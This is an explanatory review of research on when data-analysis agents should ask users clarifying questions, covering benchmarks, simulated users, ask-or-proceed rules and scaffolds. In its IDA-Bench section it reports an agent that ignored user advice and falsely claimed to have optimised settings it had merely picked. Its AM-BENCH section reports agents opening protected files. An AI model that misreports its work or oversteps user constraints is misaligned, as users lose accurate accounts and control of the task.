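In a 2026 test of clarification over several turns, a system that asked about missing details answered 57% of questions about tables correctly. When the researchers switched off one of its three kinds of clarifying question, accuracy fell to 29%. But a program simulated the user and looked up each reply in the answer key, so the test measured how much good replies help but not how often a person would give them. The one-question experiment by Stoisser and colleagues had the same limitation.

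*Tapilot-Crossing* (2024) was an early test of data-analysis agents with users whose intentions were vague. It used 1,024 interactions about five tables. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *IDA-Bench* that these tasks may not resemble real analysis because language models wrote them. Later tests start from more realistic material, but language models still play the users.

### One question with three gaps

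Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ODUTQA-MDC*, tested clarification on 209 tables about property, land auctions and developers' finances in China. The system has to find the right table, then write a query in SQL, the standard database language. The researchers removed information from each of the three main parts of these queries.

- SELECT names the column that holds the answer. The researchers replaced column names with vague phrases, so that a question about the "green coverage ratio" became "how is the environment?"
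- FROM names the table. They left out the city or district, misspelled it, or paired a city with a district that it doesn't contain.
- WHERE picks the rows. They shortened the names of housing projects and companies, so that the name in the question no longer matched the one in the table.

The researchers began with 90 question templates from an earlier dataset, found 76 that they could make vague, and expanded these into 222. Filling the templates with values from the tables and filtering the results gave 25,105 questions with answers. Of these, 5,095 are clear, 7,892 have a gap in one part of the query, and 12,118 have gaps in more than one. A language model then reworded the questions to sound more natural, with a list of forbidden words to stop it from putting the missing column names back. They checked 200 reworded questions by hand and found that every gap remained.

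One of the questions is "How is the environment of Binjiang Garden in Guangzhou City?" The system's rules take it through three clarifications.

1. A small trained classifier works out what the user wants to know. "Environment" is too vague, so the system asks the user to clarify the request. The user replies that they mean the green coverage ratio.
2. A second component checks the location. The question names a city but no district, so the system asks for one, and the user replies "Conghua".
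3. A third component combines the question and the replies into a description of the table it needs, and retrieves the land-auction table for Conghua District.
4. The last component writes and runs a query for "Binjiang Garden". It returns nothing, because no project in the table has exactly that name. The system asks about the name, and the user replies "Agile Binjiang Garden".

The system then runs a corrected query, which in simplified form is

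```
SELECT "Green Coverage Ratio"
FROM "Land Auctions, Conghua District, Guangzhou"
WHERE "Project Name" = 'Agile Binjiang Garden'
```

and reports a green coverage ratio of 25%.

### How much the replies added

The simulated user helps only when the system has correctly identified what is missing. It takes the missing value from the answer key and either puts it into a standard sentence or has a language model reword that sentence. The table shows the share of questions for which the query returned exactly the expected result.

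| Model | Older system, no clarification | Clarification, standard replies | Clarification, reworded replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 30.7% | 63.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.2% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 21.2% | 54.1% | 49.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 23.7% | 41.5% | 53.2% |
| GLM 4 Plus | 25.8% | 32.5% | 44.6% |

The first column is an unfair baseline because it comes from a different system, and the researchers had trained their own system's classifier on questions from this dataset. A better comparison is within the same system, with one kind of clarifying question switched off at a time. With Qwen3 32B and standard replies, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points without questions about the column, by 21.5 without questions about the table, and by 28.6 without questions about the rows. These losses overlap because a user's question with two gaps usually needs both filled.

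Questions about columns seem to matter least mainly because few of the test questions needed them. Of the 200 vague questions that the researchers checked, 30 had a vague column, 137 had a problem with the table and 159 had one with the rows. If the whole test set has the same proportions, about 12% of its questions had a vague column, and losing 4.5 points means losing the right answer on about 37% of those. The same calculation gives 39% for tables and 45% for rows. When a reply about the column was needed, as it is for the revenue question, it was worth nearly as much as the others.

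Rewording the replies without changing the facts also affected accuracy, raising it by about 12 points for two models and lowering it by 4 to 5 for two others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the models handle varied phrasing, and to chance.

Many errors remained after clarification. With Qwen3 32B, 97.5% of the queries ran without an error message, but about 40% ran without returning the right result. Some of these may have returned nothing rather than a wrong figure.

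An agent may be able to fill some of the gaps without asking the user. "Binjiang Garden" is part of the project's full name, so an agent could search all the Guangzhou tables for names that contain it. If it found only one, it would have the full name and the district. Wang and colleagues did not compare their system with an agent that does this, so searching might produce part of the gain from asking.

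### Agents that could ask but seldom did

Unlike the system above, which asks whenever its rules detect a gap, the agent in ConDABench decides whether to ask. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents this benchmark of 1,420 questions, built from published articles and notebooks whose data are public. Such articles often leave out choices that affect the result. For example, one question is about the ratings of low-budget horror films, and the answer depends on what counts as low-budget.

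To recover these choices, the researchers had language models write code that reproduces the published answer. For the horror films, the code uses a threshold of $1 million. GPT-4o then plays the user. It can read the code but not the published answer, and it should give the threshold only if the agent asks.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 81%, and the next best model scored 72%. But o3 asked for clarification in only 3.3% of its conversations, so clarifying questions can't explain much of its success. The researchers did not run the agents with questions switched off, so their results don't directly measure how much asking helps. The closest comparison is between the same model in two harnesses: the Assistants API, which is OpenAI's own environment for running code, and a simpler harness with a single code tool.

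| Model | Assistants API: asked | Assistants API: score | Simple harness: asked | Simple harness: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 69% | 8% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 72% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 61% | 62% | 18% | 54% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27% | 72% | 6% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 61% | 6% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 33% | 6% | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 70% | 33% | 33% |

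Four of the seven models scored higher in the harness where they asked more often, and three scored lower. The harnesses also differ in how they run and check code, so the table is not evidence that asking helps or harms.

o3 could do so well without asking partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if a code-writing model could reach the published answer from the question and the data, with hints about its mistakes. The model needed fewer than three rounds for 1,317 of the 1,420 questions, so sensible defaults were probably enough for most of them. On the other 103, o3 scored only 54%. A user's reply should matter most on these, but Dutta and colleagues do not report how often the agents asked for clarification on them.

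### A vague user and thirty rounds

Li and colleagues gave the simulated user a larger role. They built 25 predictive modeling tasks from recent Kaggle notebooks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the user and receives the goal and six to ten pieces of advice drawn from the notebook. For a task on predicting rain, one piece of advice is to fill in missing measurements with values from the same place and month. The user guides the agent step by step for up to 30 rounds, and gives details only when the agent asks or does something that conflicts with the advice. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as good as the notebook's.

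Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best score, each succeeding on 10 of the 25 tasks. They averaged 18.2, 9.2 and 5.3 turns of dialogue respectively. Claude often went ahead before the user had passed on all the advice. In one conversation, it rejected a suggestion about how to process the text data and submitted an earlier model. In another, it claimed to have optimised settings that it had simply picked.

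Gemini had the opposite problem. It asked for approval so often that it sometimes ran out of rounds. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required every agent to get explicit confirmation before making important changes to the dataset.

The researchers also tried a more forthcoming user, who passed on precise instructions a few at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on about 40% of 21 tasks with this user, compared with 24% of 25 tasks with the vaguer user. The difference is only two successes, on slightly different sets of tasks, so it is weak evidence that clearer replies help. The results are better evidence that missing information was not the only problem, because the agent still failed on most tasks when the user told it what to do.

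Success was also unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 25% of tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 5%. Both the agent and the simulated user vary from one attempt to the next, so one good conversation is weak evidence that the next will go well.

### Several ambiguities and a limited budget

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that several of the *Tapilot-Crossing* researchers helped build. It contains 600 database tasks with an average of about four ambiguities each. In one, the user asks about "urgent care", which depends on a score whose definition the researchers removed from the documentation. They designed the tasks so that an agent can solve them only with clarification. If the agent succeeds, the user makes a second request that builds on the first.

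The agent also has to ration its questions. In one version of the test, it talks to the user first, then writes its query, and the limit is

questions allowed = number of ambiguities + patience allowance

In the other version, the agent chooses when to question the user, read the documentation or try out code. Each action has a price, and the total budget is

budget = 6 + 2 × number of ambiguities + 2 × patience allowance

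A task with four ambiguities and a patience allowance of two would therefore allow six questions in the first version and provide 18 units to use in the second.

GPT-5, the newest flagship model the researchers tested, completed 8.67% of the tasks in the first version and 17% in the second. Those scores are from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do, given how fast results have risen on the Data Agent Benchmark. The more lasting result is that several models did steadily better as the researchers allowed more interaction. This is the clearest sign in the three benchmarks that a longer dialogue helps, although the researchers designed the tasks to require clarification.

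Low scores are less surprising when one task contains several ambiguities. An agent that resolves each of four ambiguities correctly 80% of the time will resolve all four only 41% of the time, if the outcomes are independent. To resolve all four 80% of the time, it would have to get each one right about 95% of the time.

### How a simulated user distorts the result

A simulated user can reveal too much because it usually has access to the correct query. Huo and colleagues observed that such users sometimes leak parts of it. For example, an agent might ask what "urgent care" means and get back a piece of finished code, which gives it part of the solution along with the definition.

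To fix this, they produce each reply in two steps. A language model first decides whether the agent's question is about one of the planned ambiguities, is another reasonable question, or is improper, such as a request for the answer. The simulated user then either replies using the relevant piece of the correct query or refuses. The simulated user in ConDABench also works in steps, first deciding whether the agent has asked for clarification, sought confirmation or given its answer.

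These controls limit what the simulated user reveals, but not the information it has. Someone who asks about the environment of a housing project probably isn't thinking of the green coverage ratio and may not know that the table has that column, but the simulated user names it immediately. Likewise, few people who wonder about low-budget horror films have a threshold of exactly $1 million in mind.

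The simulated user's information can also be wrong. One ConDABench question asks which country had the highest death rate from indoor air pollution in 1990. In the data it is Solomon Islands, but the benchmark's answer is Afghanistan because its code deletes Solomon Islands. An agent that asked which countries to exclude could be told to exclude Solomon Islands, and would score better for doing so. Such errors are uncommon. Human experts checked 275 questions and found that 93% needed no correction.

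Most simulated users never change their goals during a conversation. The tests by Wang and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues exclude users whose goals shift. The second request in *BIRD-INTERACT* extends the task without changing what the user originally meant.

The simulated user in *IDA-Bench* is less predictable. Li and colleagues used a second language model to compare the user's messages with a detailed account of the original notebook, and it found 20 departures, such as a suggestion to add a third algorithm where the notebook used two. The simulated user was given only a looser summary, so it improvised, as a colleague might. The researchers designed the second model to correct such messages, which would make scores easier to compare but the conversations less realistic.

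An agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. On ConDABench, the same agent, built on GPT-4o, scored 59% when GPT-4o played the user and 63% when Qwen3-32B did. The score rose to 69% when Qwen3-32B also graded the answers.

Some of these distortions put the agent at a disadvantage. ConDABench ends the conversation when the agent gives a final answer, even a wrong one, so the user cannot correct it. Wang and colleagues' simulated user gives no help if the system misidentifies the gap.

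### Can people answer the questions?

All of the scores above come from simulated users, but Li and colleagues also interviewed people who work with data, including a company's finance chief, an economist, a psychologist and a kidney specialist. They concluded that decisions about cleaning data and defining measures rely heavily on experience, and that analysts revise them as results come in. For example, an analyst might decide which values count as outliers only after seeing their distribution. If an agent asks before the analysis, the analyst may not know yet, or may give an answer and later change it.

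The interviews covered how people analyse data, not how they respond to an agent's questions. Zheng and colleagues did ask people clarifying questions, but about preferences they could state without knowing anything about a dataset.

The gains from clarification are most likely to carry over to real users when the questions ask for facts those users already know. Someone who asks about Binjiang Garden can probably say which district it is in and recognise its full name. Questions about the table and the rows mostly asked for facts like these and produced the largest gains in that test, although a good search might supply some of them. Gains from asking about an exact column, a threshold or a rule for cleaning data depend much more on the simulated user being able to read the answer key. More specific questions might help here. "Do you mean gross or net revenue?" gives the user two options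 to choose from, whereas a general request to clarify leaves them to work out what the agent needs.

Asking an imperfect user can be worse than guessing. Suppose that of 100 people who ask about revenue growth, 60 know which definition they need, 20 say they don't know, and 20 confidently name the wrong one. When a user doesn't know, the agent uses its default definition. The table shows how many of the 100 would get the right answer if the agent made no other mistakes.

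| | Default is right for 50% of users | Default is right for 80% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses its default without asking | 50 | 80 |
| Agent asks these users | 70 | 76 |
| Agent asks an oracle | 100 | 100 |

With the weaker default, asking still adds 20 correct answers, compared with the 50 an oracle would add. With the stronger default, asking leads to four fewer correct answers. In both cases, 20 people get a wrong answer based on a definition they supplied themselves.

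## Can an agent tell when a question is worth asking?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption to the user. To apply this rule, an agent has to estimate the chance that it has misread the request, which an overconfident agent underestimates. Several recent methods are meant to improve this estimate or to train agents to ask at the right moment. Most of the evidence for them comes from shopping, household and general office tasks, and little of it from data analysis.

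### The ask-or-proceed rule

The rule needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's default reading is wrong
- *r*, the chance that the user's reply settles the matter
- *L*, the cost of a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of the interruption

An agent that proceeds on its default has an expected loss of *pL*. An agent that asks pays *c* for certain, and if the reply settles nothing it falls back on the default, which adds an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

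*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose gross revenue is the wrong reading for 40% of the people who ask about growth, and 90% of replies settle which reading they meant. Suppose also that a wrong figure wastes 100 minutes of someone's work and an interruption takes 5. Asking then saves an average of *p* × *r* × *L* = 0.4 × 0.9 × 100 = 36 minutes, far more than the 5 the interruption takes, so the agent should ask. The average loss would be 40 minutes without asking and 9 minutes with asking, including the interruption.

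If the company nearly always reports gross revenue, so that *p* is only 0.02, the product falls to 1.8. The agent should then proceed without asking, because the average cost of proceeding is 2, compared with 5.2 for asking.

*L* is small when the candidate answers are close, such as growth of 20% and 18.9%. Asking a question would then not be worthwhile, even if both answers were equally likely.

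The rule also assumes that a reply never makes things worse, but some users confidently name the wrong definition. If *q* is the chance that a reply turns a correct default into an error, the agent should ask when

[*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *q*] × *L* > *c*

In the earlier example of 100 users, 60 knew which definition they needed and 20 named the wrong one, so *r* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2. With a default that suits 80% of users, the bracket is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04, so the agent should not ask even if interruptions had no downside.

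### How overconfidence suppresses questions

An agent has to use its own estimate of *p*. With *r*, *L* and *c* as above, it should ask whenever *p* is greater than 5 ÷ 90, or about 5.6%. If the true chance of a misreading is 40% but the agent estimates 5%, it multiplies 5% by 90, gets 4.5, and proceeds without asking because 4.5 is less than 5. Although it applied the rule correctly, its average loss is 40 instead of the 9 it would have been if it had asked.

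GPT-4o's average stated confidence on Voss's table questions was 99.5%. If a model were that sure of its reading of a request, it would estimate *p* at 0.005. With the harm of an interruption set at 5, the rule would then favour asking only if the harm of a wrong answer exceeded 1,100. An overconfident agent that decides for itself when to ask will therefore ask too rarely.

The rule should also use the agent's uncertainty about what the user means, not its overall confidence. An agent may be only 60% sure of an answer because the calculation is hard, or because it doesn't know whether the user wants gross or net revenue. The user can settle the revenue question with one word but probably can't help with the calculation.

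### Rating the request separately from the action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report these two doubts as separate scores. At every step, a single call to the model produces the following:

1. The agent reasons about the situation.
2. It rates how incomplete the request is and explains the rating. A score of 0 means there is only one correct reading, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing.
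3. It chooses an action. If the rating reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the action must be a request for clarification.
4. It states its confidence that the action brings the task closer to completion.

Matsnev compared this with two simpler methods in which the agent states one confidence figure per step. The agent's past figures stay in its history in only one of these methods. The prompts for both also included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

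The tests used five models and two sets of tasks, one in a simulated online shop and one in a text-based household. Matsnev made half the tasks incomplete by removing details such as the colour of a product or the place where a mug belonged. An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full goal and carried on.

The main measure, F1, combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concerned an incomplete task, with recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked:

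F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | F1, shop | F1, household | Tasks completed, shop | Tasks completed, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, no record kept | 0.18 | 0.39 | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| One confidence score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 41.1% |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 | 10.3% | 37.3% |

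The separate rating improved F1 a lot, but only compared with simpler methods that scored poorly. Half the tasks were missing information, so an agent that asked every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The new method only matched that F1 on the household tasks and did worse on the shopping tasks. Its better-targeted questions also did not lead to more completed tasks.

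Matsnev suggests that the extra rating uses up effort the agent needs for the task. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the goal was complete and gave only a cursory reason for its action. Across all the test sets, including three without added ambiguity, average success was 27.8% for the method that included the agent's confidence in its history and 27.0% for the one that also rated the request, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

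The confidence scores were more useful for ranking cases than as probabilities. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate for every method and test set, with an expected calibration error of 0.24 to 0.66. With the two simpler methods, its final confidence separated successes from failures well on the original shop and household tasks, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.95. On a third set, which simulates real websites, the AUROCs were only 0.42 and 0.71.

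The ask-or-proceed rule needs a probability, so a score that only ranks cases can't be used in it directly. A developer can instead tune the threshold on tasks where the right decision is known, but would have to do so for each model. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 made GPT-5.1 ask on only 4% of incomplete tasks, down from 48%, but improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88.

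### When most questions are clear

Half the tasks in that experiment were incomplete. If far fewer of the questions put to a data-analysis agent are ambiguous, the same detector will mostly interrupt users unnecessarily.

GLM-4.7 had the best result in the shop. It asked on 83% of the incomplete tasks and about 39% of the complete ones, the second rate being inferred from Matsnev's figures. The table applies those rates to 1,000 questions, using the illustrative costs above. It assumes that the default has a 40% chance of being wrong when a question is ambiguous and is never wrong when the question is clear. Savings are relative to an agent that never asks.

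| Ambiguous questions per 1,000 | Share of GLM-4.7's questions that concern a real ambiguity | Saving at GLM-4.7's rates | Saving if the agent always asks | Saving with perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 68% | 11,900 | 13,000 | 15,500 |
| 100 | 19% | 790 | −1,400 | 3,100 |
| 50 | 10% | −590 | −3,200 | 1,550 |

When half the questions are ambiguous, always asking works better than using the detector, because missing an ambiguity is much worse than interrupting the user. When one in ten is ambiguous, using the detector is still better than never asking, but four of every five interruptions are unnecessary. When fewer than about 7% are ambiguous, the agent would do better never to ask.

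These break-even points depend on the invented costs, and *r* would fall if users started ignoring the agent's questions. But the table shows why a detector that does well on a test in which half the tasks are ambiguous may still not be good enough for ordinary use.

### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that faces several open choices also has to decide which one to ask about and when to stop. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for agents that call tools, which are ready-made functions that let a model act on other software. A tool call has parameters, which are named slots for values such as a date or a destination, and the paper's SAGE-Agent tracks its uncertainty about those values. Suri and colleagues, like Matsnev, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions.

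They treat the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's intention. The agent scores each possible question by its expected value of perfect information:

value of a question = expected result once the answer is known − expected result of acting now

It then takes off a cost that discourages redundant questions.

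The revenue question shows how such a calculation works. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the user means gross revenue and, independently, a 0.9 probability that the user wants duplicate rows removed. Its best guess at both is right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Asking which revenue column to use would raise that to 0.9, a gain of 0.36. Asking about duplicates would raise it only to 0.6, a gain of 0.06. If a question must add more than 0.12 to be worth asking, the agent asks about the column. Asking about duplicates after that would add only 0.10, so the agent removes them without asking.

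Suri and colleagues report that SAGE-Agent asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than strong baselines based on prompting or on other measures of uncertainty. They also used the uncertainty estimates to weight the rewards in training. On When2Call, a test of whether a model recognises when a tool call is appropriate, this raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion. (Here "parameters" means the numbers a model learns in training.)

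These results come from tool calls, which have a fixed list of slots to fill. A data-analysis agent that writes its own code has no such list, so it must first identify the choices its code will make. For some of these choices, the table's columns at least provide a finite set of options. A model also still has to estimate the probabilities. If the agent above had put the chance of gross at 0.95, the question about the column would have been worth only 0.045, and the agent would not have asked it.

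*Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, a workshop paper closer to data analysis, describes an agent that summarises biomedical data spread over several tables. The agent selects tables several times separately and treats disagreement between the selections as a sign of uncertainty. This kind of signal doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment, but it misses choices that the agent makes the same way every time.

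### Rewarding a useful question

Training can also teach a model to ask before answering. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) builds such training from ordinary questions with known answers. A language model removes or blurs details that the answer depends on and lists them in a checklist. One medical question, for example, loses the patient's age, his history of diabetes and high blood pressure, and the fact that his chest pain was acute. In another version of the task, all the facts remain, but the user confidently asserts something false, which the model being trained has to correct.

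A second language model acts as both user and judge. It reveals a missing detail only if the model being trained asks for it, and it gives a reward at each turn.

| What the trained model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some items on the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about every item on the checklist | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1.0 |
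| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

The training starts from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and reinforces behaviour that earns more reward. Zhao and colleagues report that it consistently improved the accuracy of the answers, how well the model's questions covered the missing details, and the efficiency of the dialogue. They tested the model on AskBench, a set of 800 dialogues built from questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. None of the dialogues involved analysing a data file.

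The rewards are better suited to teaching a model what to ask than whether to ask. Every training question had something removed or something false added, so the model never earned a reward for answering a clear question straight away. The penalty for an off-target question discourages some needless asking, but a developer who wanted to avoid over-asking would have to add clear questions to the training set in realistic proportions.

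### What agents do when details are missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents without special training ask for clarification. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Eight of the tasks involve processing data or producing reports, such as totalling sales by region under a company policy. The rest include scheduling meetings, repairing software and setting folder permissions.

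Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents that asked a question got no reply. To estimate the effect a reply would have had, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. A run succeeded only if it finished the work and respected the constraints. On complete tasks, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

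| What the request lacked | Runs that asked | Success observed | Success estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 32% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 12% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 16% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimated gains came almost entirely from completing unfinished work. When the goal was missing, some agents sensibly stopped and asked for it. In a task on folder permissions, for example, GLM-5.3 read the policy and then asked which permissions the user wanted.

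Clarification would have prevented few constraint violations because the agents hardly ever asked about constraints. When constraints were missing, about 95% of runs did something the complete instructions forbade, such as opening protected files. Answering the agents' questions would have lowered that only to an estimated 91%. Among the 5% of runs that did ask, answers would have raised the success rate from zero to an estimated 65%.

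This is another case of underestimating *p*. An agent can easily see that a request with no goal is incomplete, but it has no reason to suspect that a prohibition is missing. The test is also harsh here, because it grades agents on rules they never saw. In one task, the altered instructions even encouraged the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, which the missing rule had forbidden.

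How often agents asked for clarification seemed to depend more on the harness than on the model, largely because of one harness, NullClaw. Average request rates ranged from 6.8% to 18.2% across the five models. NullClaw averaged 26.6%, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. Without NullClaw, the models differed more than the harnesses.

How often an agent asks depends more on the combination of model and harness than the average for either one suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in the NullClaw harness but only 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (11%) than in OpenClaw (19%). A developer therefore can't predict how often a model will ask in one product from its behaviour in another.

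The gains in the table are estimates. They assume that the user's reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent then does as well as if it had that information from the start. They also don't count any violation the agent committed before it asked.

### Acting and holding back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when not to, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

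In one task, the user wants a briefing based on a policy document that should be the approved 2024 version. The file's description gives 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent should point out the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back on 59.1% of those where they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting, with 79.0% against 76.5%. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for holding back.

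Accuracy varied widely with the kind of problem. On average, models got 67% of pairs right when the agent lacked a tool it needed, 51% when the instruction omitted a required value, 39% when the requested action was ambiguous, and 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. The gross-or-net question is most like the ambiguous actions, and company data often contains conflicting evidence.

When the problem became apparent only during the task, 74% of the failures to hold back happened after a tool had already shown the agent the evidence. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between recognising an ambiguity and asking about it in plain questions. Inspecting the data more would not have helped these agents unless something also made them act on what they found.

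Skill at the tasks did not bring better judgement about when to stop. The average model was very slightly more likely to fail the version of a task that called for stopping when it passed the version that called for acting. Liu and colleagues conclude that making models better at completing tasks will not by itself close the gap.

About half the pairs involve a report, a check or an analysis, which makes them more relevant to data work than tasks that change something, such as sending an email. Models held back correctly on 61.8% of these and 58.5% of the others. But language models generated the tasks and their environments, and each model attempted each task only once. Holding back also counted as correct whether the agent refused or asked, so the scores don't show how many agents would have asked a question the user could answer.

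### A mandatory check or the agent's discretion

The agent decides whether to look for missing information when the check is discretionary, but the harness requires it to look before every analysis when the check is mandatory. The agent still asks the user only if the check finds something worth asking about.

Matsnev's experiment comes closest to comparing the two. The agents that kept their confidence in history could ask if they thought the goal was ambiguous. The new method also required them to rate the request and gave them a more detailed prompt on how to judge it. In the household tasks, the agents asked about 70% of incomplete tasks on average, up from 41%, while precision (the share of questions that were needed) stayed at 71%. In the shop tasks, they asked about 48%, up from 19%, and precision rose from 27% to 45%. Making agents look for gaps therefore helped them find more without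 increasing the share of needless questions.

Requiring an agent to rate each request still relies on the agent's own judgment. GPT-5.1 had to rate every request in the shop but asked about only 11% of the incomplete ones. In data analysis, the two prompts that Stoisser and colleagues tried led most agents either to ask about clear tasks or to miss hidden metrics, so adding an instruction to ask is not a reliable fix.

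A stronger check would let the harness stop the agent. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the request is underspecified, something is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent must then ask, verify or hand the task over. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that harnesses let agents ask before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement, but they did not test this.

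For data analysis, a mandatory check could rely less on the agent's opinion of itself by using the data and past replies:

1. The harness lists every column that could match the user's term.
2. The agent computes the answer for each.
3. If the answers are close, the agent proceeds, because *L* is small.
4. If they are far apart, the harness estimates *p* from what earlier users chose and applies the ask-or-proceed rule.

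For the revenue file, the answers are 20% and 3.3%. If 30 of the last 100 users who asked about revenue meant net, *p* is 0.3 and *p* × *r* × *L* is 27 using the earlier figures, so the agent asks. None of these studies tested such a check, and it would add several calculations to every request. It would also miss that a single column called "revenue" excludes returns, unless someone had documented this.

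## Does it help to make the agent state its assumptions?

Making an agent plan its work first and check its answer afterwards raised the share of known data problems it reported from 74% to 90%, without any reply from a user. Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026) ran this experiment at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and described it in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. Some of the gain may come from repairing badly formatted answers. The experiment also tested problems in the data rather than uncertainty about what the user meant. Other researchers have since tested disclosure on ambiguous requests.

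### Ten families of flawed data

The benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten families of tasks in which an agent turns raw files into a table ready for analysis. The files cover subjects such as river flow, climate, food inspections and online retail. Each family contains at least one hazard that the agent should report, such as measurements in the wrong unit, data that cover only part of what the user needs, or two sources that disagree.

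Chen and Arifuzzaman illustrate the danger with a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 share index on each date. It puts all the company codes for a date in one cell. A program that read only the first code in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of monthly returns, but for one company instead of the whole index.

Each family has one version with no hint and two or three others, most of which point to a particular hazard, making 33 versions in total. To score a run, one program compares the prepared data with reference values, and another searches the agent's written answer for keywords that show it raised the right caveats. A run passes only if the data are correct and the required caveats are present.

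How often capable models reported a hazard depended heavily on its type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported unit problems in all 19 cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed one. But when the data's documentation described a different format from the one in the files, Sonnet failed to report the mismatch in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku in all 18.

### Planning first and checking afterwards

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a harness that follows a procedure called Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve.

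1. **Plan:** the model reads the task once and outlines the goals, the files that probably matter and the topics the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the agent does the work as usual with this outline in its instructions. It should depart from the outline if the data contradict it.
3. **Verify:** a model reviews the submitted answer, and an ordinary program checks the format of each file. If the format is wrong, the answer fails whatever the model thinks of it.
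4. **Resolve:** the harness sends a failed answer back with corrections, or refers the task to a person.

They compared Haiku with and without the procedure on 39 combinations of task and prompt, three times each. Sonnet without the procedure served as a reference.

| | Haiku alone | Haiku with the procedure | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats reported | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| Average task score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
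| Runs that passed | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Text processed per task (million tokens) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

With the procedure, Haiku's average score rose by about 25%. It scored higher than Sonnet at roughly a quarter of the list price, although Sonnet still passed more often. For hazards that the prompt had not named, Haiku's reporting rate rose from 57% to 74%, so it still missed about a quarter of them. These hazards matter most in ordinary use, because a user who knew about a hazard would probably mention it.

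The rise in the average score was 0.181. Chen and Arifuzzaman examined the records of the runs and divided it as follows.

| Source of the change | Points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +0.103 | 57% |
| More tolerant reading of submitted answers | +0.087 | 48% |
| Retrying after verification | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks on which the procedure did worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Planning let the agent start with a clear idea of the goals and files instead of improvising. The gain was larger when the prompt said only to clean and prepare the data. On the six combinations with this kind of prompt, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.95.

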